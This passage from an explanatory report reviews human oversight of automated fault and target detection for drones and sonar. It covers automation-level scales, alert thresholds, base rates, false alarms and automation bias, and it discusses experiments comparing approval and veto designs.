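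An operator who also watched the unfiltered readings could still notice the fifth fault, but would then be doing part of the work of step 1. The fault might also get worse until the filter selected it, though by then the operator would have less time to respond.

The comparison between steps 2 and 3 changes if operators make mistakes. The expected number of serious faults caught is

faults caught = serious faults × share shown × share of those that the operator recognises.

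If operators recognise 90% of the serious faults they see, they catch an average of 5 × 1 × 0.9 = 4.5 at step 2 and 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6 at step 3. But reviewing 100 alerts, nearly all of them false, could make people careless. If they recognised only 70% at step 2 and 95% at step 3, they would catch an average of 3.5 and 3.8, so they would catch more with the filter even though it removes one of the five faults.

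With this filter, step 3 catches more faults if the operator's recognition rate at step 2 is below 80% of the rate at step 3. Whether that happens in practice depends on how people respond to long runs of false alarms, which cannot be determined from the definitions.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Cook and Smallman drew on a much older scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote vehicles that searched for, recovered and handled objects underwater. Thomas Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. He and Verplank had not intended them as a guide to design. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) quotes a remark that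 Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took them.

The scale has ten levels, and later writers have reworded them. The table follows the American Bureau of Shipping's version, which appears in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). For each level, the right-hand column gives the nearest of Cook and Smallman's steps for detection.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest step |
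|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action | 1. Fully human |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | 2. Human delegated |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | 3. Human supervised |
| 4 | Suggests one option | 3. Human supervised |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | 3. Human supervised |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion | 4. Nearly autonomous |
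| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | 5. Fully autonomous |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | 5. Fully autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | 5. Fully autonomous |
| 10 | Decides everything, acts and ignores the person | 5. Fully autonomous |

The match is approximate because the ten levels describe choosing and carrying out an action, whereas Cook and Smallman's definitions describe selecting alerts. Comparing them means treating the decision to count a reading as an anomaly as the action. Level 1 also varies between versions of the ten-level list. In the version on the construction wiki Designing Buildings, the person does the task and then hands it to the computer to carry out, so even the lowest level involves some automation.

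The shorter scale loses two useful distinctions. One is between offering a few options and recommending a single one, since levels 3 to 5 all fall within step 3. This makes little difference to detection, where several alerts can be correct at once, but it matters more in assessment. An operator who sees three possible causes of overheating has to compare them, while one who sees only "failing pump" may accept it without considering a faulty sensor.

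Levels 7 to 10 differ in what the operator learns after the software has acted. Suppose the software detects the overheating engine at step 5 and passes the problem to other software, which turns the drone around. At level 7, the operator receives a message explaining this. At level 8, the operator has to ask. At level 9, the operator receives a message only if the software decides to send one, and at level 10 the operator may never be told why the drone is coming home. The operator can't stop the detection at any of these levels, but an operator at level 7 is much better placed to notice a mistake and deal with its consequences.

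Other short versions group the levels differently. The American Bureau of Shipping reduces the ten levels to four, and groups a timed veto with acting first and informing the person afterwards. Cook and Smallman separate these, which seems wiser, because only the veto lets someone prevent a mistake. An eight-level version in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation* separates approval, veto and acting before informing, but merges the last three of the ten levels into one.

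The definitions of the steps are more reliable than their names, because different sources use similar names for different steps. Cook and Smallman use "human delegated" to mean that the operator reviews every alert. Guidelines from Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, use it to mean that the system starts an action but a person must confirm the decision, which is closer to step 3. A British code of practice for unmanned vessels uses "delegated" to mean that the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, as at step 4.

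The term "human supervised" is even more likely to cause trouble. In Cook and Smallman's scale, nothing takes effect until the operator approves it. In the Bureau Veritas guidelines, which the National Academies also reproduce, the system acts without waiting for a response and keeps the person informed. Someone who wants to approve each alert could order a "human supervised" system and get one that only reports what it has already done.

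## Alerts the operator must review

At step 2, the operator reviews an alert for every out-of-range reading. Many of these alerts may be false, and an operator who has dismissed dozens of them may be slow to believe the next one. The number of false alarms depends largely on where engineers set the limits. Experiments with simulated drones show how false alarms affect operators.

### Setting the threshold

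A fault that leaves every reading within limits produces no alert, so misses can occur even at step 2. Tighter limits reduce misses but increase false alarms.

Signal detection theory separates the threshold from the quality of the evidence, which it calls sensitivity and writes as d′:

d′ = (average reading when failing − average reading when healthy) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average. Suppose software compares each engine's temperature with the temperature a model predicts. Healthy engines match the prediction on average, with a standard deviation of 5°C. Failing engines average 16.5°C hotter than predicted, with the same standard deviation, so d′ is 3.3. The table shows how four thresholds would perform if the readings followed a bell curve and one check in 1,000 involved a failing engine.

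| Alert if hotter than predicted by | Failing engines caught | False alarms per 1,000 checks | Share of alerts that are real | Best threshold if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 99% | 159 | 0.6% | 8,500 false alarms |
| 8.25°C | 95% | 49 | 1.9% | 1,000 false alarms |
| 12°C | 82% | 8 | 9% | 84 false alarms |
| 15°C | 62% | 1.3 | 31% | 12 false alarms |

The last column comes from comparing costs. An alert is worth raising if

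probability of a fault × cost of missing it > probability of no fault × cost of a false alarm.

If each false alarm costs $1,000 and a missed failure destroys a $1 million drone, the best threshold is 8.25°C, even though only about one alert in 50 is real. For a $12,000 drone, the best threshold would be 15°C.

Designers usually choose low alert thresholds because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*). Designers of software that looks for mines in sonar images likewise accept extra false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a mine (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*).

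The cost calculation treats the 500th false alarm as no more harmful than the first. But if false alarms make operators slower to act on real alerts, each one does harm beyond the time it wastes, and the best threshold is higher than the table indicates.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

An alarm can be right about 95% of engines and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose it catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of checks on healthy engines, and one check in 1,000 involves a real fault. In 100,000 checks, there are 100 faults and 99,900 healthy readings. The alarm sounds for 95 of the faults and for 4,995 of the healthy readings, so the share of alerts that are real is

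95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

This share is called the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, which is how often a check involves a fault. With the same alarm, 16% of alerts would be real if one check in 100 involved a fault, and 95% would be real if half of the checks did.

An operator with 15 aircraft, each checked once a minute, would get about 45 false alarms an hour. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take seven and a half minutes, which might be manageable. But the operator would have to treat each alert as possibly real, even after finding that about 98% of earlier alerts were false.

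The absence of an alarm, on the other hand, is strong evidence that a reading is healthy. The alarm misses five of the 100 faults and is correctly silent for 94,905 healthy readings, so only about one in 19,000 readings without an alarm is a fault.

Better detectors help less than their accuracy figures might suggest. At this base rate, a machine-learning detector that caught 99% of faults and raised false alarms in 1% of healthy checks would still be wrong in 91% of its alerts. A detector that caught 95% of faults would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alerts to be real. Accuracy figures for detectors of vehicle faults or sonar contacts therefore need to be recalculated for the base rate of real missions, especially if engineers tested the detector on equal numbers of faulty and healthy cases.

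If the software alerts only when two checks agree, and their errors are independent, it catches 90% of faults, its false-alarm rate drops to 0.25%, and about 27% of its alerts are real. Errors in temperature and oil pressure readings might be independent, but two temperature readings taken a minute apart on a hot day would probably both be wrong for the same reason.

### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting promptly when the alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. An operator who complies with an engine temperature alarm drops other work to deal with it, and one who relies on it does not check the temperature until it sounds.

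Given this distinction, false alarms should reduce compliance, because the operator learns that an alert may be wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, because the operator learns that a fault may not trigger an alert and has to keep checking the readings. This checking takes attention away from other tasks, so misses could also harm performance on tasks unrelated to the alarm.

Either kind of dependence can be excessive. An operator who complied with every alert in the example above would interrupt other work for thousands of healthy readings. The response is appropriate when it suits the alarm's actual error rates and the effort of checking.

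### The 2005 simulated-aircraft experiment

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested these predictions by tracking pilots' eyes. 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone on ten short legs, the first for practice. Their main job was to fly to a target, inspect it with a camera and answer a question, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they looked for small camouflaged targets in the camera image.

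Pilots also had to watch gauges that showed the health of the aircraft's systems. Ten times during the experiment, a system failed for 30 seconds. If the pilot did not report the failure in that time, the screen flashed red and an alarm signaled that they had missed it. Some failures occurred during simple flying and others while the pilot was busy inspecting a target.

One group of pilots had no aid, and a second had an audible alert that sounded for every failure and gave no false alarms. A third group's aid was prone to false alarms, giving three and missing one failure. The fourth group's aid was prone to misses, missing three failures and giving one false alarm. Wickens and colleagues describe both imperfect aids as 60% reliable because each made four errors against ten failures. They told the pilots which kind of error to expect but not how often.

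| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
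| Share of time looking at the gauges, low workload | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of time looking at the camera image, low workload | 50% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When the pilots had little else to do, every group found all the failures, and the groups with any of the three aids responded in less than half the time taken by pilots with no aid. But when the pilots were busy, those with either of the unreliable aids detected far fewer failures than those with no aid.

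The aid prone to false alarms alerted pilots to nine of the ten failures, and nine of its 12 alerts were real. Yet the pilots caught only 42% of the failures. A pilot who reported a failure at every alert would have caught about 90%, if the aid's single miss was no more likely in busy periods than in quiet ones.

The eye movements help explain why. When an alert sounded, pilots with this aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect aid. They then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the other group before responding. Those delays took up most of the 30 seconds available.

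Pilots whose aid was prone to misses looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert, so their compliance was high. Their reliance was low, and in quiet periods they watched the gauges more and the camera image less than pilots with no aid did. This extra watching did not help them detect failures in busy periods. They may have stopped checking the gauges when they were busy, but the attention figures cover only quiet periods.

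Pilots without an aid first looked at the gauges after 19 seconds on average, which is longer than the average response time of 11.5 seconds, so the two averages must cover different failures or pilots. The statistical tests of detection appear to include only 30 of the 39 pilots, with seven or eight in each group. The differences in finding camouflaged targets were small enough, given the sample size, that they could easily be due to chance.

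Each pilot also heard only one or three false alarms. Being told that an aid was prone to false alarms may have influenced the pilots as much as hearing the alarms did. An operator who had used an alarm for months would know much better how reliable it was, and could respond to it either more sensibly or more dismissively.

### Do false alarms reduce reliance too?

The 2005 experiment repeated part of an earlier project and added eye tracking. In that project, described in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens ran two similar experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Meyer's distinction predicted this pattern, and Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance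 were "relatively independent."

Eye-tracking data showed that pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, even though the false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure. They seemed to have come to distrust the aid when it was silent as well as when it gave an alert.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. The aid prone to false alarms sounded for all 40 failures and for 32 of the 40 healthy trials. The aid prone to misses gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

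Before any failure or alert, the tracking error of students with the aid prone to false alarms averaged 243, compared with about 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. If false alarms affect only compliance, these students should have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, since silence always meant that nothing was wrong, and their joystick control should have been as good as with a perfect aid. The error with the aid prone to misses was 182, which was not significantly different from the error with the aid prone to false alarms.

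False alarms harmed detection more than misses did. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms were worse at telling failures from healthy trials than students with no aid (d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03). They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to real alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, so the misses had not reduced their compliance. They also caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, whereas students whose aid was prone to false alarms wrongly accepted 35% of its false alarms.

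Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might reduce reliance. Unlike a miss, an alert interrupts the other task. A false alarm is also easier to notice than a miss, so it may make people think the aid is generally bad. Or people may watch the gauge in advance to judge the next alert quickly, although in this experiment their judgements were slower.

Wickens and Colcombe found contrary evidence in experiments where student pilots controlled a cursor while watching a display that warned of approaching aircraft. The warning system made equal numbers of false alarms and misses in one experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in another. Pilots complied less promptly with the second system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and controlled the cursor better. They had more time to look before answering, and the paths of two approaching aircraft become clearer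 as the aircraft get closer. A failing engine may also become easier to recognise with time, but the operator may be able to do less about it by then.

The experiments used very different false-alarm rates, which may explain part of the disagreement. The students' aid sounded in 80% of healthy trials, while the second traffic system sounded for 47% of aircraft that posed no threat. An aid that constantly interrupts people may disrupt their other work even if they trust it when it is silent. False alarms can therefore fairly clearly slow responses to alerts, but it is less clear that they always make operators distrust an aid when it is silent.

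The review and experiments in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) give some support to the idea that people treat alerts and silences separately. Across earlier studies, people more often acted on alerts without checking them when a larger share of the alerts were real, and more often accepted silence without checking when silence was more often correct. In Schuler's experiments, people adjusted to the two rates independently.

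### Giving operators a way to check

Ignoring an alarm is different from checking it, though either can delay action. Step 2 requires the operator to check the alarm, which is feasible only if the control station provides the evidence and the operator has time to look at it.

Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, in which the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to verify an alarm, they ignored many of the alarms from the less reliable systems. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. A heavier workload on their other task made them ignore alarms again.

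These results suggest that an engine alert should appear with the temperature, its recent trend and the value the model predicted. They also suggest that easy access will not be enough during the busiest parts of a mission, since the 2005 pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges even with them on the same screen.

Showing how confident the software is may not help an operator judge whether an alert is right. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level of warning to the traffic alerts. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, similarly reports that people performed about as well with yes-or-no advice as with graded judgements. Their performance improved with the aid but remained inefficient in every format tested. A confidence score may still help the operator decide which alerts in a long queue to deal with first.

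### The 70% line

In a review published in 2007, Wickens and Dixon proposed that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70%. They defined reliability as the share of all cases that the aid gets right:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases.

They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. Some studies that tested several levels of reliability received scores of 2 and −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

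The basis for the exact figure is weak. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, which was considering whether to show air traffic controllers more of the warnings from its conflict-prediction software. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of just whether it was significant. Their fitted line was

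effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%.

Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, both by Dixon and his co-authors at the University of Illinois and described above. Without these two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. In every comparison where the aided task was people's only task, they did better with the aid. One visual-search aid helped a lot even though only 23% of its alerts were real. The 70% line may therefore apply more to busy operators than to users of aids in general.

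Reliability is also hard to define when faults are rare. The alarm in the base-rate example is 95% reliable, although 98% of its alerts are false. A broken alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable, because 999 of every 1,000 engines are healthy. The experiments with simulated drones largely avoid this problem by leaving out long periods when the alarm is correctly silent, but their percentages therefore cannot be compared with an engineer's figure for a real system. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's software, which comfortably exceeded the 65% mark if they counted many correct silences and fell below it if they counted none.

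A fixed threshold also ignores how accurate the operator is. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* offers a more sensible rule, that people should do a task themselves unless the system discriminates better than they can. A 75% reliable aid could help someone who is right 60% of the time but hinder someone who is right 90% of the time. The rule needs some adjustment for an operator who has too many aircraft to inspect each one properly.

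A reliable aid does not guarantee much benefit. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid whose d′ was 3, or about 93% correct with a neutral threshold. They used it so poorly that their combined performance was close to that of the least efficient models the researchers considered. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that drivers ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether overall reliability was high or low.

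The 70% rule of thumb is useful mainly as a warning that a poor aid can be worse than none. A designer would learn more by testing operators with and without the aid, at a realistic workload and with faults as rare as is practical.

### Tired operators and sonar cues

Operators who search sonar images for mines and other threats have a similar reviewing task. Unmanned vehicles scan the sea floor, and software marks possible threats. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested trained military personnel on this task after they had been awake for about 24 hours.

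The analysis covered results from 36 people, who each searched four sets of realistic sonar images. The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each set contained five objects of the main target type. The software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each one. They could also mark targets the software had missed. Everyone did one of the first two sessions without the software and the other three sessions with it.

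The software made little difference when people were rested. They found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it, and their ability to tell targets from other objects was also about the same. They rejected about a fifth of the software's correct cues and accepted about a quarter of its wrong ones.

People's detection rate changed little as they became tired. They found 80.5% of the targets in the midnight session and 78.3% the next morning, although their average alertness score had fallen from above 80 to 58 out of 100. However, they became worse at judging their own accuracy. By the last session, they were more confident about their false alarms than they had been when rested, and their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether a detection was correct. This matters because commanders use the operator's confidence when deciding what to send to investigate an object.

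Smith and colleagues expected the cues to protect people from the effects of fatigue, but the experiment could not show whether they did. No participants worked without cues when tired, so performance might have held up without them. The tired sessions also always came last, so practice could have hidden some of the effect of fatigue.

The results are more reassuring than those of the 2005 experiment because the imperfect cues did not worsen people's performance. But these participants had only one task, could work at their own pace for up to three hours, and could return to earlier decisions. Smith and colleagues do not give the software's hit and false-alarm rates, for security reasons. They say only that it matched systems already in service, so the study cannot show how good current sonar detectors are or whether they fall above or below the 70% line.

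### Hazard warnings that operators can feel

An operator looking at a camera image may be slow to notice a visual alert. Vibrations on the operator's body could draw attention to a hazard without giving them more to look at. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a laboratory experiment.

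Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone. In each trial, a sound signaled a hazard, and then up to three other vehicles closed in from different directions. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate where each vehicle was, or both. For drones, the vest's back panel showed the other drone's horizontal direction, and the front panel showed whether it was above or below.

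After each trial, they rated their own situation awareness and workload.

| Vehicle | Information | Average awareness score | Average workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Cameras only | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car | Vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Car | Both | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Cameras only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone | Vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone | Both | 21.5 | 5.8 |

People felt more aware with the vest than with the cameras alone, and did not report a significantly higher workload. The drone was harder to monitor than the car, which is unsurprising because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight positions on the ground.

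The evidence does not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that vibrations alone are enough for hazard awareness. Participants reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but the paper does not state how often they were right. Its rating method tends to reflect people's confidence, which the undersea study shows does not always match their accuracy.

The vest's cues also appear to have been correct every time. A vibration would probably be harder to ignore than a light on a screen. That would help in a real engine failure but could make 45 false alarms an hour more disruptive. Testing the vest with an alarm that is usually wrong would show whether operators still responded promptly or learned to ignore the vibrations.

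## Approval and veto

An unanswered alert waits under approval (step 3) but takes effect under veto (step 4) when the time runs out. An operator who answered every alert correctly and in time would get the same result either way, so the choice matters mostly when the operator is busy or not paying attention. The default may also affect how carefully operators check alerts, but only experiments can show whether it does.

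### Twenty-four alerts in ten minutes

Suppose software flags 24 values from a group of drones in ten minutes, and the operator needs 40 seconds to check each one. The operator can check 15 alerts in that time, leaving nine unchecked. Those nine keep waiting if the system requires approval, but they take effect when their time limits expire if the operator only has a veto.

Suppose also that one flagged value in three is serious, as with the filter in the earlier example, and that the operator checks alerts in no particular order but judges every checked alert correctly. The average effect on errors would be as follows.

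| Alerts | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults the operator confirms | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms the operator dismisses | 10 | 10 |
| Serious faults the operator never checks | 3 wait | 3 take effect |
| False alarms the operator never checks | 6 wait | 6 take effect |

Three serious faults get no response under approval. Under veto, six harmless readings count as faults, and some healthy drones may fly home unnecessarily. Which is worse depends on the consequences of a late response compared with those of a needless one.

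The best order for checking alerts also differs between approval and veto. Under approval, the operator should start with the alerts most likely to be real, because those are the ones that need a person's agreement. If the software could rank them perfectly, the first 15 checks would cover all eight serious faults and leave only false alarms waiting. Under veto, the same ranking would let nine unchecked false alarms take effect, so the operator should start with the most doubtful alerts. A perfect ranking in that order would let them dismiss 15 of the 16 false alarms while the eight real alerts took effect by themselves. A control station that always puts the most convincing alert at the top therefore suits approval better than veto.

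If alerts keep arriving at this rate, the waiting list under approval grows by nine every ten minutes. An alert that joins the end of the list after ten minutes waits six minutes for the operator. One that joins after half an hour waits 18 minutes, so an engine with ten minutes left would fail before the operator reached its alert. Under veto, the list cannot grow in this way because old alerts drop off it, but this makes the overload harder to see.

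The operator could handle all 24 alerts by spending 25 seconds on each, but if a proper check takes 40 seconds, part of each check would have to be skipped. Approval probably creates more pressure than veto to shorten checks, because unanswered alerts stay on the screen. An operator who clears the list by agreeing to everything has in effect moved to step 5, although the log will record that a person approved every item.

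Waiting also limits how many vehicles one person can manage. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) simulated three kinds of delay: the time an operator takes to get oriented and deal with a vehicle, the time other vehicles spend in a queue, and the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs attention. Adding these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to notice when a vehicle needed attention. Veto-type automation should remove most of the queueing, but this slowness still cut predicted capacity by 36%. These are predictions from a model, but they point to a weakness of the veto, which doesn't require the operator to respond every time but still depends on the operator noticing when a response is needed.

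### Experiments with several simulated aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, approval and veto. They also varied the accuracy of the automation's advice, with 95% as one setting. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2006) reports that approval gave the best performance and situation awareness. Approval had significant advantages over manual control, while the results for veto were mixed. A likely explanation is that manual control did not relieve operators' workload, while veto left them too little involved to keep track of events.

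Ruff and other colleagues ran a second study, published in 2004, and found no such difference. Cummings and Mitchell criticise both studies for applying one level of automation to everything from flying the aircraft to running the mission. The results therefore cannot show whether approval helped people to detect problems, assess them or plan.

Cummings and Mitchell avoided this in their own experiment by varying only the automation of the mission loop. Twelve people, recruited for their military, pilot or drone experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy targets at set times. The aircraft flew themselves. Three people worked with each of four kinds of support:

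- a table of text showing the schedule
- a coloured timeline of the same schedule
- the timeline with predictions of when the operator would be overloaded, and recommendations for moving a target's deadline
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator could veto in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand

After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The events included new threats, new targets and system failures.

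In the easier session, the kind of support made no detectable difference to the overall score. In the harder session, people who received recommendations did significantly worse than everyone else, including those with the plain table. Cummings and Mitchell consider the recommendations the closest match to approval in Ruff and colleagues' 2002 study, so their result is roughly the reverse of that study's.

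The match is loose, however, because operators had to request each deadline change themselves, and an outside authority could refuse, whereas approval involves accepting or rejecting a finished plan. Operators made many requests to prevent predicted overloads, treating an overload forecast for 15 minutes ahead as just as certain as one due within five, and they neglected more immediate work. The poor scores are better evidence against that forecasting display than against approval.

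The veto group is the better-known part of the study because Cummings and Mitchell found "evidence of automation bias" there. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendations without looking for evidence against them. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft attacked it. Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the harder sessions. The veto group destroyed more of these than the timeline or recommendation groups, even though it scored highest on questions about what was currently happening in the mission. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that its members had become content to let the computer fire.

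That may be true, but the data hardly establish it. The differences in mistaken attacks between groups were not statistically significant, and with three people in each group, one careless participant could have produced them. The people with the plain table also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. They fired every weapon themselves, so reliance on automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes. Another possible explanation is that participants missed chat messages because they were rushed.

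The experiment also tested planning and weapon release. It does not show how people would treat a list of suspected engine faults.

### How often approvers catch errors

Approval is a safeguard only if the person approving can recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 757. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict, while air traffic control sent instructions for the automation to carry out. In some descents, the instructions contained goals that could not both be met. In others, the instructions were sound but the automation proposed to carry them out in the wrong way.

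The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor system feedback and the pilots' difficulty predicting the system's behaviour.

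This test involved planning on a crewed aircraft, but the main difficulty would also arise with a drone. An operator who approves the message "engine overheating" may think they are agreeing only to a diagnosis. If approval also causes other software to shorten the route and drop the last two tasks, they have agreed to much more than they checked. The approval screen would need to show those consequences as well as the temperature.

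Experience did not protect the pilots. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, similarly concludes from aviation that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users.

One possible remedy is to warn people when the automation is likely to be wrong. Gutzwiller, Clegg and colleagues (2013), in *Predicted Failure Alerting In A Supervisory Control Task Does Not Always Enhance Performance*, tested this in a task where people supervised automated planning. An additional aid alerted them to possible anomalies in the plans. Some people had the aid throughout training, and others received it only after gaining some experience of the task.

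The aid occasionally changed people's decisions, but it did not consistently improve their performance, and it did not make them better at rejecting bad plans. One possible reason is that a warning helps people detect a problem but not assess it. Someone who learns that a plan may be faulty still has to find the fault, as with the Reaper's altitude alert. The warning is also automated and can be wrong, so the person has to decide which of two programs to trust.

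Approvers can also reject proposals that were right. With software that is usually correct, this second error can outweigh the first. A reviewer removes more mistakes than they add only if

share of proposals that are wrong × share of those rejected > share that are right × share of those rejected.

In Smith and colleagues' study of fatigue, sonar operators rejected about a fifth of the software's correct cues and about three-quarters of its wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same with software that was right 90% of the time, operators would wrongly reject 18 of every 100 cues and rightly reject only 7.5. Wrong and right rejections would be equal if the software were right about 79% of the time.

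People would probably reject fewer proposals from more accurate software. Approving a wrong proposal and rejecting a correct one are also rarely equally serious. Launching a weapon by mistake is so serious that preventing it might justify many needless refusals. But the calculation shows why adding an approver does not automatically make a system more accurate. The same applies to an operator with a veto, although one who has time to review only some proposals can block fewer correct ones.

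### Identifying targets with four drones

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct comparison of approval and veto for a task resembling assessment. The study analysed results from 41 people, more than half of whom had never flown a drone. Each person supervised four simulated drones that searched several routes for soldiers. The drones photographed possible targets, and the person had to make sure each was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of the mission, the person chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy.

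Each participant completed four five-minute missions, one in each condition, and the order varied between participants. In the manual condition, the software found targets but did not label them. In the advice condition, it suggested a label, which the participant had to select from a menu. In the consent condition, the menu already showed the software's label, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the software labelled and filed each target automatically, and the participant could open the file and correct it.

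The last of these is closer to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person, than to the veto of step 4. The label took effect at once, and the person could change it later, with no time limit for objecting.

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Distress score | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 of 41 |
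| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 of 41 |

On the first three measures, consent and veto were both significantly better than manual control and advice, but not significantly different from each other. The larger gap was between advice and consent, although both require a person's agreement and belong to step 3. The main difference was whether the menu already showed the software's answer. The wording also differed slightly. Under advice the software "thinks" a target is an enemy, while under consent it has "marked" the target as one. Small design choices within a step can evidently matter more than the choice of step.

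Approval seemed to do better than veto at catching the software's mistakes. In each mission, the drones overlooked two targets and, in every condition except manual, gave two others the wrong label. Under veto, people left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the overlooked targets than in any other condition, including manual control. Rebensky and colleagues suggest complacency as the reason, but they give no significance tests for these comparisons, and the numbers of wrong routes are too small to be strong evidence.

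Human review looks less effective when the scores are compared with what the software would have achieved alone. Rebensky and colleagues count 26 targets in a mission, of which the drones found 24 and labelled 22 correctly. If the score counts overlooked targets as failures, someone who did nothing in the veto condition would have scored about 85%. The average was 88.5%, which is equivalent to correcting about one of the software's four mistakes. The consent score was only slightly higher. On the same assumption, people who labelled every target themselves did no better than someone who left all the labelling to the software would have done.

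The pace may be part of the reason, since people had five minutes to label 24 targets, an average of 12.5 seconds each, while also watching four video feeds. Some people disliked letting the software decide first, and others described consent as "the perfect balance of teamwork". But the average effectiveness ratings for consent and veto did not differ significantly.

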